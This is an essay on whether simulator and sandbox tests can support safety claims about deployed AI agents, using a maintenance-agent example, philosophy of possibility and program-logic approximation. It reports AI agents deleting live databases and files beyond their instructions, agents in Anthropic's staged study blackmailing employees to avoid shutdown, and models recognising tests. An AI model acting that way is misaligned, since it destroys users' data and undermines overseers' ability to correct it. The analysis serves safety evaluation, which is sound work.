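# Whether simulated environments can support safety claims about deployed AI systems

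## What is claimed when a simulated test is offered as evidence of safety

Before developers release an artificial intelligence (AI) system, they usually run it in an artificial environment, record what it does, and offer the record as evidence that the system is safe. The environment may be a simulator, a program that stands in for the part of the world the system will act on and computes how that part responds. It may be a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the system's actions from reaching anything outside. Some developers also use a world model, which predicts what happens next given a state and an action, and is usually learned from data.

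A safety claim concerns deployment, the use that follows testing, with real users, data and consequences. It states that, under stated conditions, a named harm will not occur or will occur no more often than a stated rate. A test result concerns only the simulator or sandbox. For Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, the central problem of such testing is determining which claims about the deployed system a result from a bounded environment can support.

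### A maintenance agent with a clean record

Suppose a company has built a maintenance agent, a language model with tools for reading logs, restarting services and freeing disk space on the company's servers. The company runs the agent on 10,000 simulated maintenance tasks. The logs show no unauthorised deletions, meaning no cases where the agent erased data without being told to. The company now wants to deploy the agent on its live servers.

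OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model, notes that simple instructions such as "clean the folder" can hide commands that destroy data. On 24 April 2026 PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, lost its live database and backups in nine seconds, according to its founder, Jer Crane. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that a coding agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 deleted them with a single call to the firm's cloud provider. The agent's explanation, which Crane published and Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) reprinted, was that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, the copy of a system on which engineers try out changes. A model's account of its own errors is weak evidence about their cause. PocketOS recovered its data two days later, according to Geo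 News' *AI agent goes rogue, deletes entire production database of company*.

### From "no deletion in these runs" to "deletions will be acceptably rare"

The company's argument has at least seven steps, and any one of them can fail while the others hold.

1. If the logs show no deletion, no deletion took place. This holds only if the scoring program looks for deletions. A score that tracks task success alone puts a minor syntax error and the deletion of a whole branch of code in the same column, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out. The paper cites an analysis by Levy and colleagues of web agents working under a written safety policy, in which nearly 40% of the successful tasks involved a violation of the policy.

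2. The agent could have deleted something and did not. A simulated account without the right to delete gives a clean record to any agent, careful or reckless. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), a study of how ordinary requests lead computer-using agents into harm, includes a rubric for this. A candidate harm scores zero if the environment makes it impossible, for instance because the agent lacks the files or permissions it would need.

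3. Further runs in the same simulator would go equally well. Language models vary from run to run, so the 10,000 tasks are a sample, and a sample without failures is compatible with a failure rate that is low but above zero. The figure of 10,000 also flatters the evidence if the tasks are variations on a few dozen templates.

4. The tasks in deployment resemble the simulated ones. Statisticians call a difference between the two mixes a distribution shift. OpenAI has a test of destructive actions that measures whether a coding model can finish its work without overwriting changes that the testers insert. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model GPT-5.6 Sol does well on it. OpenAI also describes a session among its own staff in which a user authorised the deletion of three virtual machines (computers that exist only as software). The model could not find those names, and ran destructive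 cleanup on three other machines without asking. Overwriting someone's edits and wiping the wrong machine are different routes to lost data, and a good score on the former is thin evidence about the latter.

5. Real servers respond as the simulated ones did. Engineers speak of fidelity, the closeness of the match in the respects that matter to the claim. Suppose the programmer who wrote the simulator had assumed, like the PocketOS agent, that deleting a staging volume touches nothing but staging. The simulator would then have scored the fatal call as harmless.

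6. The company releases the system it tested. The system under test is the AI model together with its tools, instructions and settings, and any of these can change between test and release. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), existing benchmarks for agents test the model or its surrounding software in isolation and bypass the prompts at which a user would approve or refuse an action. Users change settings too. The investor Matt Shumer reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had removed almost all the files on his Mac, and eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* adds that he had turned on a full-access mode, which lets the agent run directly on the computer.

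7. The resulting rate is acceptable. No simulator can settle this. One deletion per 100,000 tasks means one every two days for a company that runs 50,000 tasks a day. Whether the company can live with that depends on its backups, on what the agent deletes and on who bears the loss.

Singh and colleagues propose a fixed wording for such results. For the maintenance agent, it would read roughly as follows: in this simulator, under these assumptions and with this method of counting, the agent made no unauthorised deletion across these tasks, with this much uncertainty; the result supports, but does not by itself prove, the claim about live servers. They sort the assumptions into six groups: fidelity, coverage (which tasks and faults the test includes), observability (which events the testers can measure), containment (what limits the damage if the agent misbehaves or the sandbox fails), transfer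 (why the result should hold elsewhere) and governance (who can audit the evidence and how it connects to a wider safety argument).

They argue that a result misleads when an assumption is left unstated and the reader fills in the most favourable version of it. That seems a fair account of how over-claiming happens. But a company can state every assumption and still be wrong about several. Showing that the simulated servers resemble the real ones requires evidence from the real servers, which the 10,000 runs cannot provide.

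### Why developers simulate at all

The most obvious reason to test in simulation is that live tests can be dangerous. Measuring how often an agent wrongly deletes data on live servers could destroy customers' databases. Some important events are also rare. A nearly full disk, an expired credential and a half-finished backup might coincide on live servers once in several years, while a simulator can stage the combination a hundred times in an afternoon. Live trials also cost more, because someone has to watch them and repair what breaks.

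Simulated tests are also repeatable, because engineers can reset the simulator and run a second version of the agent from the same starting point. OpenAI did this when it compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its predecessor, GPT-5.5. It restarted both models from the same points in earlier coding sessions, so differences in the work users brought could not explain differences in behaviour.

These advantages come with a drawback that scientists in other fields know well. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised February 2026), researchers usually turn to simulation where data are sparse and where ordinary experiments are out of reach for principled, practical or ethical reasons. But the main way to validate a simulation, meaning to check that its model represents the target well enough, is to compare its output with observations. The observations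 needed for validation are therefore scarce in the cases where simulation is most useful.

### Four arrangements of system and world

People use the word "simulation" for quite different arrangements, and the weak point of the evidence moves from one to the next.

In climate science, both the system and its world are simulated. Researchers write equations for the atmosphere and the oceans, and a computer solves them approximately, step by step. Where a process such as cloud formation is too small for the model's grid, they use a simpler mathematical description. Every conclusion therefore depends on how well the mathematics represents the real atmosphere and oceans. The counterpart for the maintenance agent would be a mathematical model of an agent, perhaps a program that picks each command with a fixed probability, acting on a model of a server. Such a program might help engineers plan backups,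 but it would be poor evidence about what a particular language model will do.

Most simulated safety tests of AI put the real AI model into a simulated world. In the maintenance agent's 10,000 tasks, for example, the language model is the one the company intends to release, and a program generates the servers' replies. In OpenAI's similar comparison of its two coding models, a separate AI model simulated the tools, using a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of earlier tool calls and responses, and the original session. To check realism, OpenAI had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models being compared, try to identify the real session in each pair of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated session 42% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were undetectable.

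Testers can also let the real model act on real software inside a sandbox. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, describe two well-known examples. WebArena gives agents working websites that the testers host themselves, and OSWorld gives them real desktop applications on virtual machines that the testers can reset. A maintenance agent in such a sandbox would issue a real delete command to a real database program, which would delete a disposable copy. Because the software is real, the remaining doubt is about what the sandbox leaves out, such as years of accumulated clutter, other people's work in progress and connections to outside services. Zhu and Cai warn against generalising from success on a self-hosted replica to safe operation on live accounts, where the consequences spread to people who are absent from the test.

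A world model can work differently again, by predicting the effects of an action before the agent takes it. Zhu and Cai note that the phrase covers several things, among them internal models for planning, video generators that respond to actions, and explicit structured simulations. What separates all of these from an agent is that an agent pursues an objective and selects actions, while a world model only predicts or supplies an environment. Their examples include V-JEPA 2, a system that learned from over a million hours of video and under 62 hours of robot footage, and that robot arms in two laboratories then used to plan movements towards a goal image. For the maintenance agent, a world model could forecast the state of the server after each proposed command, and a filter could block any command with a forecast deletion. The safety claim would then depend on how often the forecast misses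 a real deletion. (Developers can also use a world model as the simulated world in which they test an agent, in which case it is a simulator like any other.)

A regulatory sandbox, a legal arrangement under which an authority supervises limited trials of a product, is something else despite the name.

### The object of the claim is in the room

Putting the real AI model into a simulated world is closer to training a real pilot in a flight simulator than to forecasting the weather. Philosophers of science have argued over a related distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes Gilbert and Troitzsch, who held in 1999 that an experimenter controls the actual object of interest, while someone running a simulation experiments with a model of it. By that standard, a simulated test of a real AI model is partly an experiment. The company doesn't need to show that a set of equations fairly represents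 its agent, because the agent itself produced the commands.

Critics of Gilbert and Troitzsch reply that real experiments do not always manipulate their exact targets either. A chemist studying a river, for example, tests a sample of its water. On this view, both experiments and simulations need a substantial argument for external validity, the claim that a finding in the laboratory applies outside it. This also applies to the maintenance agent. Testing the real model removes one source of doubt, but it does not reduce the doubt about whether the simulated servers, tasks and users represent the real ones.

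Two complications have no counterpart in climate science. The first is that the model is only part of what the company will release. Zhu and Cai analyse a configured system with four parts: the model, the harness (the software that supplies its prompts, memory, tools and permission checks), the environment, and the person or institution that delegates the task. A simulated test contains the model, perhaps the harness, and stand-ins for the other parts. The second complication is that an AI model, unlike a simulated storm, may be able to recognise a test and act differently in it. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

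### Four kinds of claim

How much any of this matters depends on what the company wants to say about its agent.

The weakest claim is that the system can do X, and one genuine instance is enough to establish it. If Crane's account is right, the PocketOS case establishes that a coding agent can destroy a live database and its backups. The July 2026 complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol are the same kind of evidence. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), a text marked as AI-generated, classes them as an incident. The complaints can't give a failure rate, because they come without a count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong. An instance in a simulator is slightly weaker evidence than one on a live server, since the simulator may have made the act too easy. OpenAI concedes this about the emulated network it uses to test models' hacking ability.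 The network has less clutter than a real one and no defenders who might interrupt an attack.

A claim that the system does X at rate r requires much more. The testers need tasks in the same proportions as in deployment, the same settings, and a reliable way to count how often X occurs. OpenAI tried to meet these conditions when it had GPT-5.6 Sol answer a sample of past ChatGPT conversations, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would break its harassment policy. It also runs the model on a set of deliberately difficult conversations, but warns that the error rates on these do not represent average traffic. The difficult set is useful for comparing models, but it can't be used to estimate the rate in deployment.

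The company wants to claim that its agent makes unauthorised deletions at a rate of at most r. An upper limit is in one way easier to support than an exact rate, because the test doesn't have to be fully representative. If the simulated tasks lead the agent to make unauthorised deletions more often than real tasks will, a low count still supports the limit. But the company has to show that the simulated tasks do this, and it needs enough runs to support the limit.

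The reasoning settings used in a test also matter. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reports that the company runs safety tests at the lowest settings, where the model does the least intermediate thinking, because they cover the vast majority of use. It runs capability tests at the highest settings to find an upper bound. Testing safety at the lowest settings is sensible for a chatbot but could be wrong for a maintenance agent, since OpenAI suspects that GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to overstep instructions comes partly from its persistence at the highest settings. An agent that will work at high settings should therefore be given the deletion test at those settings.

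The strongest claim is that the system cannot do X, and simulated runs alone almost never establish it. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the level of hacking ability it labels "High", but said it could not rule this out because the model had passed all three tests it considers necessary for that level. It therefore applied the matching safeguards. OpenAI had judged earlier models to be below High partly because each had failed at least one of the tests. Inferring inability from failure is reasonable, because a model that fails on an easy network will probably fail on a hard one, but it assumes that the testers got the model to do its best.

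A claim that the maintenance agent "cannot" do something would have to rest on a barrier. If the agent's credentials do not permit deletion, the claim depends on those credentials and the software that enforces them, regardless of which model gives the commands. By default, similar barriers prevent OpenAI's Codex agents from accessing the network or editing files outside the current workspace. Users can lift these restrictions, after which the claim no longer holds.

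## Logical, physical and nomological possibility in a simulator

Whether an agent "can" delete a database depends on what the speaker holds fixed. An agent whose credentials don't permit deletion can't delete anything, but the laws of physics don't stop an administrator from widening those credentials. Williamson gives a similar example in *Modal Science*, a philosopher's draft chapter on possibility in the natural sciences. From his chair, he can reach his keyboard but not his bookshelves, although the laws of physics don't preclude his reaching them. When he says he can't, he is holding fixed the position of the chair and the length of his arms. A simulator also holds a great deal fixed, so a report that an agent can or cannot do something in it means little until the reader knows which conditions were fixed.

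### Consistency with a set of laws

Let S be a statement such as "the agent deletes the live database", and let L be the set of statements that the speaker holds fixed. S is possible relative to L if and only if S and L are consistent, meaning that no contradiction follows from the two together. In symbols:

L, S ⊬ ⊥

Here ⊥ stands for a contradiction and ⊬ means "does not yield". S is necessary relative to L if S follows from L, and impossible if the negation of S follows from L. The definition comes from the philosopher of science Norton (2022), in *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, and the notation follows Gyenis (2025), in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility*. Norton calls possibility relative to any L "logical possibility", but most philosophers use that term only when L is empty.

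When L is empty, S is logically possible as long as it contains no contradiction. It is logically possible for an agent to delete a database by telepathy, but not to delete a database and leave it intact.

For physical possibility, L contains the laws of a physical theory, so what is physically possible depends on the theory. A delete command that travels faster than light is consistent with Newton's laws, which set no speed limit, but not with special relativity.

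For nomological possibility, L contains the laws of some domain, such as physics, chemistry or economics. L can also contain an operating system's permission rules, although they are not laws of nature. Relative to those rules, a program cannot delete a file without the necessary permission.

Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, describes laws in a way that suits simulators well. In a universe of two particles under Newtonian gravity, six numbers give the positions of both particles at any moment, so each arrangement is a point in a six-dimensional space and each complete history is a curve through that space. Before any laws are applied, every curve is a candidate history. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation allow only some of them. A sequence of events is nomologically possible if it occurs in at least one history that the laws allow, and nomologically necessary if it occurs in all of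 them.

### Whether the laws must be laws of physics

Philosophers disagree over whether physical and nomological possibility are the same. Gyenis reports that some authors treat the terms as synonyms, while others take nomological possibility to be the wider notion, which also covers what is possible according to modern inorganic chemistry, for example. He knows of no other difference in usage. Chen treats them as synonyms, which is natural in a book whose laws are all fundamental laws of physics. Williamson speaks of "the laws of nature" and adds a stricter condition, that S and the laws must be jointly possible in the broadest objective sense. Freedom from formal contradiction may not guarantee this. For example, "Socrates is Plato" entails no logical contradiction, but he holds that the two men could not have been the same person.

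The wider usage is more convenient for simulated tests of AI, because few of these tests compute any physics. Their rules concern file permissions, error messages and what a user types next. Such rules may have exceptions, but Norton points out that no known law of physics applies universally either. General relativity fails at very small scales, and quantum theory fails where gravity is very strong. Gyenis adds that general relativity and the Standard Model of particle physics strictly contradict each other, so a set L that contained both would make nothing possible. He therefore prefers to say "possible according to theory T". A claim based on a simulator likewise needs to specify the simulator and its version.

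### What could be, and what may be so for all anyone knows

"Possible" can also refer to epistemic possibility, which concerns what may be the case for all some person or group knows. Objective possibility is about how things could be, whatever anyone believes.

Williamson uses an example to distinguish objective from epistemic possibility. Let n be the actual number of inhabited planets. Everyone can be certain that there are not fewer than n inhabited planets, since n is by definition the number there are. But there could have been fewer, or even none, so an objective possibility need not be an epistemic one. An epistemic possibility can also be objectively impossible. Nobody knows whether life exists elsewhere, so n may be less than 2, or it may be at least 2. But the order of the numbers could not have been different, so whichever of these statements is false of the number n is objectively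 impossible.

The two meanings are easy to confuse in a test report. If the engineers have not yet checked whether the maintenance agent's credentials allow it to delete data, "The agent could delete the live database" is true in the epistemic sense. If they then check and find that the credentials do not allow it, the sentence becomes false in that sense, although the agent has not changed. OpenAI made an epistemic statement when it said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the company's "High" level of hacking ability. OpenAI could have said the same about a model well below that level, because the statement described the limits of its own knowledge.

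The two senses also call for different responses. If a deletion is possible only in the sense that the engineers haven't ruled it out, they should investigate further. If they have established that the agent can delete the database, they need a barrier, or evidence about how often deletions will happen.

### The simulator's rules as its laws

A simulator has its own L, which consists of the code that computes the next state of the simulated world from the present state and the agent's action, together with the starting states that the testers load. If the program implements L correctly, every run is consistent with L, so a single run in which S happens proves that S is possible relative to the simulator's L. This proof is not statistical, so a second run would not strengthen it.

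Running the simulator also doesn't show whether its rules, L, hold on live servers. Suppose the programmer has assumed that deleting a staging volume affects nothing else. L then implies that the live data survive when the agent deletes the staging volume. They will survive in every simulated run, so more runs add no evidence for the assumption.

The agent's commands do not follow from L, however, because the real model issues them. A simulated disaster therefore has two parts. That the agent issued a delete command after reading certain messages is an actual event, and the company doesn't need a theory of possibility to establish it. That the command destroyed live data is a consequence computed from L. The agent's behaviour carries over to live servers if the same messages can reach it there. The destruction carries over only if live servers respond to the command as the simulated ones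 did. (Philosophers disagree about how far any model can justify a claim that its target could behave in a certain way.)

### Simulators that allow too much or too little

Whether a simulation result carries over to the real system depends on how two sets of histories relate. Let R be the set of histories the real system can go through, and M the set the simulator's rules allow. The simulator over-approximates the real system if M contains every history in R (R ⊆ M), and under-approximates it if R contains every history in M (M ⊆ R).

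The terms come from the study of computer programs. *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024) describes two proof systems that correspond to them. In Hoare logic (1969), a proof guarantees that if a program starts in a state in P and finishes, it finishes in a state in Q. Q therefore includes every end state the program can reach from P, and may include some it cannot. In O'Hearn's incorrectness logic (2020), a proof guarantees that the program can reach every state in Q from some state in P, but Q may omit some reachable states.

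A small program illustrates the difference. It adds 1 to a whole number x that starts between 0 and 9, so x ends between 1 and 10. The condition "x is positive" over-approximates the end values, because it correctly excludes 0 but also allows values that x cannot reach, such as 57. "x is 3 or 4" is an under-approximation. Both of its values are possible, but it leaves out others that x can reach, such as 7.

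Software engineers use both over-approximation and under-approximation. *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023) explains that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program is correct, so methods for proving correctness over-approximate what programs do. If such a method finds no error, there is none, but it may raise many false alarms. The tool Astrée works this way and has proved the absence of run-time errors in millions of lines of safety-critical code. Microsoft's Sage looks for security bugs partly by running programs, and actual runs under-approximate what a program can do. *Mizzle* (2026), a paper on finding bugs in programs that do several things at once, credits O'Hearn with observing that under-approximation is what justifies a tool that reports only real bugs. Such a tool can still miss whole classes of bug. For example, *Mizzle* describes an earlier logic, CISL,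 that does not detect bugs arising when parallel parts of a program exchange data.

The same reasoning applies to simulators, with histories in place of end states. A simulated deletion is not a deletion on a live server, so "the same history" has to mean a history that matches in the respects relevant to the claim, such as the order of commands and which data they remove.

| Simulator | A run shows a failure | No failure in any history the rules allow |
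|---|---|---|
| Over-approximation | The failure may be spurious | The real system cannot fail in this way |
| Under-approximation | The real system can fail in this way | The real system may still fail |
| Neither | The failure may be spurious | The real system may still fail |

Suppose the maintenance agent deletes the staging volume whenever the disk is full. It matters whether the staging volume also holds live data and whether a fresh backup exists, which gives four combinations. Suppose also that the cloud provider does not allow live data on a volume without a fresh backup. Then only three of the four combinations can occur.

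A simulator that allows all four combinations over-approximates the real server. The engineers try each combination and find that live data is permanently lost when the volume is shared and there is no backup. This is a false alarm, because the provider's rule excludes that combination. If they had found no permanent loss in any of the four, they could have concluded that none would occur on the real server.

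Another programmer assumes that staging and live data never share a volume. The resulting simulator allows two combinations, both of which can occur on the real server, but it leaves out the shared volume, so it is an under-approximation. No live data disappear in either combination. On the real server, however, the agent will delete live data when the volume is shared, and someone will have to restore them from the backup.

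A third programmer includes shared volumes but wrongly assumes that they never have backups. This simulator is neither kind of approximation, because it shows a permanent loss that cannot happen and omits a recoverable loss that could occur.

Most simulators allow some things that can't happen in the real environment and exclude others that can. OpenAI's emulated network, for instance, has no defenders, so it allows attacks that defenders might stop. It also lacks a real network's clutter, so it excludes situations that the clutter could create. Simulated tools that are themselves AI models have a similar problem, since they may return replies that no real tool would give and fail to reproduce some that real tools do give. Logic alone therefore doesn't justify inferring from a simulator's results that a failure can or can't happen in deployment. The inference also requires evidence that the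 simulator is accurate in the respects relevant to that failure.

A further difficulty is that a test samples only some of the histories the rules allow, while the guarantee from an over-approximation requires that none of them contain the failure. An agent that chooses among 20 commands at each of 30 steps can produce about 10³⁹ sequences, and 10,000 runs cover almost none of them. *Mizzle* notes a similar limit on many tools for checking parallel programs. They avoid false alarms, but the bugs they can detect depend on which runs they explore and how deeply.

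An over-approximating simulator is therefore less useful for testing than it first appears. The runs are a subset of M, and M contains histories that are not in R, so a failure in the sample may be spurious, and a clean sample does not rule out a failure elsewhere. To guarantee that there are no failures, engineers would need a formal proof that covers every history without listing them all. Otherwise they have to settle for a statistical bound on the failure rate. Sampling is less of a problem with an under-approximation, because any failure in the sample is still one that the real system can produce.

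### A sandbox without a network

Suppose the company now tests its agent on real software in a sandbox that blocks all network traffic. The block is part of L, so "the agent sends customer data to an outside server" is inconsistent with L. No data leaves the sandbox in 10,000 runs, but the result would be the same for any agent, as with the simulated account that had no permission to delete. The company would learn more by counting the agent's attempts to open a connection, which L allows even though they fail.

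If the live agent will have network access, the sandbox under-approximates R because it excludes some of the histories in R, so the absence of leaks in the sandbox does not show that leaks are impossible in deployment. If the agent deletes local files in the sandbox, the same deletion is possible in deployment, provided that the live server can present the agent with the same files, permissions and messages.

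But blocking the network also changes what the agent does. When a download fails, the agent may try to finish the task another way, perhaps by deleting installed packages and rebuilding them from old copies, which it would never have done with a working network. Live networks occasionally fail too, so the deletion is still possible in deployment, though probably much rarer than in the sandbox. However, if the sandbox returns an error message that no live network would produce, the resulting history may have no real counterpart, in which case the sandbox is not an under-approximation.

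The company might instead deploy the agent behind the same block. "No data leave over the network" would then follow from the rules in deployment too, and the simulated runs would add little beyond some evidence that the block works. That evidence is useful because the rules the engineers documented may differ from those the machine enforces. If the firewall has a hole, a leak is possible under the actual L even though the documented L rules it out.

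### Norton's objection to mere consistency

So far, "possible" has meant "consistent with the rules". Norton thinks this is too weak for most of what scientists want to say about the world. He is an empiricist, meaning he believes people learn facts about the world only from experience. On his account, a statement is empirically possible relative to a body of evidence from actual experience if that evidence gives it some inductive support, which may fall short of proof. A stricter version requires the support to exceed a chosen threshold. A statement is necessary if the evidence compels it.

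Mere compatibility with the evidence doesn't meet this standard, because the evidence may be irrelevant. A record of coin tosses is compatible with both the statement that dinosaurs once lived and its denial, and it supports neither. Norton similarly objects that epistemic possibility derives possibility from ignorance. Levitating wizards in a universe cut off from this one are epistemically possible, because nothing anyone knows rules them out. The term doesn't distinguish them from mountains on the far side of the moon, which were also epistemically possible before the Apollo missions. But astronomers had good evidence for those mountains, since they could see others on the near side and knew something about how mountains form.

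Norton holds that whether evidence supports a conclusion depends on background facts about the subject. Gyenis repeats his example of two arguments of the same form: several samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all bismuth does; and several samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all wax does. The first is strong because chemical elements generally have fixed melting points, and the second is weak because waxes generally do not. An argument from simulation can have the same form: "The agent deleted nothing in 10,000 simulated tasks, so it will delete nothing in the next 10,000 live ones." Its strength likewise depends on whether live servers and tasks are enough like the simulated ones.

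Norton's account creates a problem for safety, however, because there may be no evidence for a type of failure that nobody has studied, and without evidence nobody can assert that it is empirically possible. This gives no reassurance, since nobody can assert that the failure is impossible either, but a company in a hurry could easily take it as reassurance. Epistemic possibility remains useful here, despite Norton's complaint. OpenAI based its caution over GPT-5.3-Codex on it, which seems sensible. A regulator who acted on every epistemic possibility would never approve anything, though, so someone eventually has to ask which possibilities are supported by evidence.

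### A sleeper who levitates

Gyenis accepts Norton's notion of empirical possibility but disputes his claim that physical possibility is a case of it. Gyenis argues that physical possibility, as usually defined, requires only consistency with the laws of a theory, so it is a case of what Norton calls logical possibility, with the laws as L. Gyenis's simplest example is an empty universe. The laws of every physical theory that scientists have regarded as fundamental since the seventeenth century are consistent with a world containing nothing. Yet the evidence for those laws came from laboratories and observatories, and it shows that the world isn't empty.

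His most vivid example comes from quantum mechanics. Someone glances at their partner, who is asleep in bed, and looks again two seconds later. The theory gives a probability for each thing the observer might then see. The probability that the partner is still asleep could be so close to 1 that the difference appears only after more decimal places than there are atoms in the universe. But there is still a nonzero probability of finding the partner laughing, jumping on a chair or levitating above the bed. Levitation is consistent with the laws of quantum mechanics and with the state of the room two seconds earlier, so it is physically possible according to the theory, but in Norton's terms the evidence compels the conclusion that it will not happen.

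Gyenis also discusses Norton's example from classical mechanics. A point-like ball sits at the top of a specially shaped dome, and Newton's laws allow it to start rolling at any moment without a cause. Gyenis denies that this is empirically possible, because it relies on idealisations that are false of real matter, such as a surface that can exert an arbitrarily large force. Relaxing the idealisations removes the result. Testers could treat a surprising failure in a simulator in the same way. For example, if the simulated server replies instantly and the failure disappears when they add a realistic delay, it probably results from the simplification.

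Gyenis proposes conditional inductive possibility as an improvement on mere consistency. A claim is possible in this sense if the relevant part of the actual evidence, together with a hypothesis that the full evidence does not compel, gives it inductive support. He then grades such claims by how well the evidence supports the hypothesis. For example, the possibility that a stone ball on an imagined slope on Mars will start to roll deserves to be taken seriously, because the evidence supports the existence of such slopes. The ball on the dome gets the lowest grade short of outright contradiction, because the evidence compels the conclusion that its hypothesis is false.

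This scheme fits a simulated test better than the bare formula does. The testers' scenario is H, and the failure is S. If the agent deletes live data when a full disk, an expired credential and a half-finished backup coincide, the next question is how well the evidence supports that combination occurring on live servers, which maintenance records could help to answer. A scenario in which reading a log file corrupts the disk would deserve much less attention, even if the agent handled it equally badly.

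Gyenis sets aside as trivial any case where S follows deductively from A⁻ and H, because the assumptions then already contain the conclusion. Some simulated tests are trivial in the same way. If the script deletes the live database at step 12 whatever the agent does, a report that the database "could be lost" only restates part of the script.

### From "possible" to "how likely"

The levitating sleeper has a close counterpart in language models. At each step, a model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and under the standard formula that probability is never exactly zero. Unless developers exclude the least likely tokens, as they often do, almost any sequence of commands is consistent with the way the model works, including an unprompted command to delete everything.

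"The agent can delete the database" is therefore true, in the sense of physical possibility, of almost any agent that has the necessary permissions, however rarely it would do so. It is true of an agent that would delete the database in one task out of a trillion and of one that would do so in one task out of a hundred. At a company that runs 50,000 tasks a day, the first would cause a deletion about once in 55,000 years, and the second about 500 times a day.

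Norton's thresholds partly fix this, but they have to be applied to the right statement. He illustrates the stricter version of his account with a threshold of 0.001. Getting no heads in ten fair coin tosses (probability about 0.00098) is then not empirically possible, but getting none in nine (about 0.00195) is. Suppose the maintenance agent wrongly deletes data with probability 0.0009 per task. By the same threshold, a deletion in the next task is not empirically possible. Yet the company should expect about 45 deletions a day, and if the tasks are independent, the probability of at least one is so close to 1 that Norton would call it empirically necessary. He similarly notes that the possibility of two stars having the same mass grows stronger as the neighbourhood under consideration grows larger. A safety claim therefore has to specify the amount of use as well as the harm.

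Showing that a harm is impossible is more informative than showing that it is possible, because a harm that is inconsistent with the rules that hold in deployment will not happen, however many tasks the agent runs. But a useful maintenance agent needs permission to delete some things, and no permission rule can distinguish a disk full of rubbish from a disk full of someone's unfinished work. For the deletions that the rules must allow, the company needs evidence about how likely the agent is to delete the wrong things.

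## What a staged scenario can show about what an AI system could do

Testers sometimes stage a situation to find out whether an AI system will do a particular harmful thing. In a much-discussed 2025 example, *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic examined whether AI agents could become an insider threat to the companies that use them. According to the summary in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026), in up to 96% of cases, agents built on models from all the leading providers blackmailed employees to avoid being shut down, although the users had asked for nothing harmful.

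The result is alarming, but it is easy to dismiss because the testers made up the situation. Philosophers of science have long argued over the similar problem of how an openly unrealistic model can establish anything about the real world.

### Schelling's dimes and pennies

Their favourite example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation, first published in 1971. *Credible Worlds* (Sugden, 2000) repeats the instructions from Schelling's later book. The reader marks out an eight-by-eight grid and scatters dimes and pennies over it to stand for two groups of people, leaving some squares empty. A coin is "content" if at least one-third of the coins on the squares touching its own, including diagonally, are of its own type. The reader moves each discontented coin to the nearest empty square where it would be content, and continues until no discontented coins are left.

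A dime with eight neighbours needs at least three dimes among them to stay put. Suppose it has exactly three and one moves away. Only two of its seven remaining neighbours (29%) are now dimes, so it has to move too. Its arrival elsewhere can then dislodge a penny. A penny with two pennies among its six neighbours has just enough to stay, but a dime arriving next to it lowers the share to two in seven. One move can set off many others, and the coins very strongly tend to end up in separate blocks. Sugden confirmed this with a computer program.

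The model's rules let a coin stay in a mixed neighbourhood, even in the minority, as long as the minority is not too small. The model therefore offers what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation. It describes a mechanism that could produce segregation, without establishing that the mechanism did so in any particular city. The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff thinks the model mattered partly because it contradicted a hypothesis people took seriously, that segregation must result from racist preferences. A single possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something must be true, or a claim such as "this AI model would never blackmail anyone".

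The counterexample has to be possible for real cities, though, and moving coins around a grid does not establish that by itself.

### Universality, credibility and physical conceivability

Philosophers have proposed several accounts of what could justify drawing conclusions about the city from the grid. Each requires the modeller to know something beforehand.

Batterman and Rice appeal to universality. *Modeling Multiscale Patterns* defines a universality class as a set of systems that behave similarly despite physical differences, which may be drastic. If Schelling's grid and a real city belong to the same class, the streets and rents missing from the grid don't affect whether segregation appears. But the modeller has to know that they belong to the same class. Varying the model provides some evidence. Sugden found that segregation kept appearing when he changed the model's parameters, and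 he is fairly confident that it would also appear on a board of triangles or hexagons. He concedes, however, that this reasoning only leads from some models to other models, and gives no reason to think that a real city such as Norwich behaves like any of them.

Sugden himself relies on credibility. He thinks of Schelling's grid as a possible city, alongside real ones such as New York, and compares a good model to a realistic novel. Readers expect the characters in such a novel to act as people like them would, even if the events never happened. In a credible model, the assumptions fit together naturally and fit what is known about causes in the real world. Schelling could assume that many people have mild preferences about their neighbours because psychological and sociological evidence supported it. On this account, the modeller has to know beforehand, perhaps only tacitly, how people and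 cities generally work.

Michela Massimi's *Two Kinds of Exploratory Models* (2022) concerns models in physics whose subject is known not to exist, such as Maxwell's model of the ether, or is only hypothetical, such as the supersymmetric particles in models used at the Large Hadron Collider. She argues that both kinds invite people to imagine or conceive something about the subject, and that both give knowledge of what is possible. Her notion of physical conceivability requires, roughly, that what people imagine agree with the laws of nature as they know them, so they have to know the relevant laws beforehand. This requirement rules out a great deal in particle physics but almost nothing in a model of a city or a company's servers, because hardly any scenario a tester would think of breaks a law of physics.

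### Credible stories about impossible things

Sjölin Wirling, in *Is credibility a guide to possibility?*, objects that a credible story can describe something impossible. In Philip K. Dick's *The Minority Report*, the police arrest people before they commit their crimes, with the help of individuals who can foresee them. The story is coherent, and nothing in it indicates that such foresight may be impossible. An early twentieth-century story about a machine that disturbs the ether would have seemed credible to a reader who didn't know that physicists had abandoned the ether. If models are credible in the same way as stories, some credible models will describe impossible systems.

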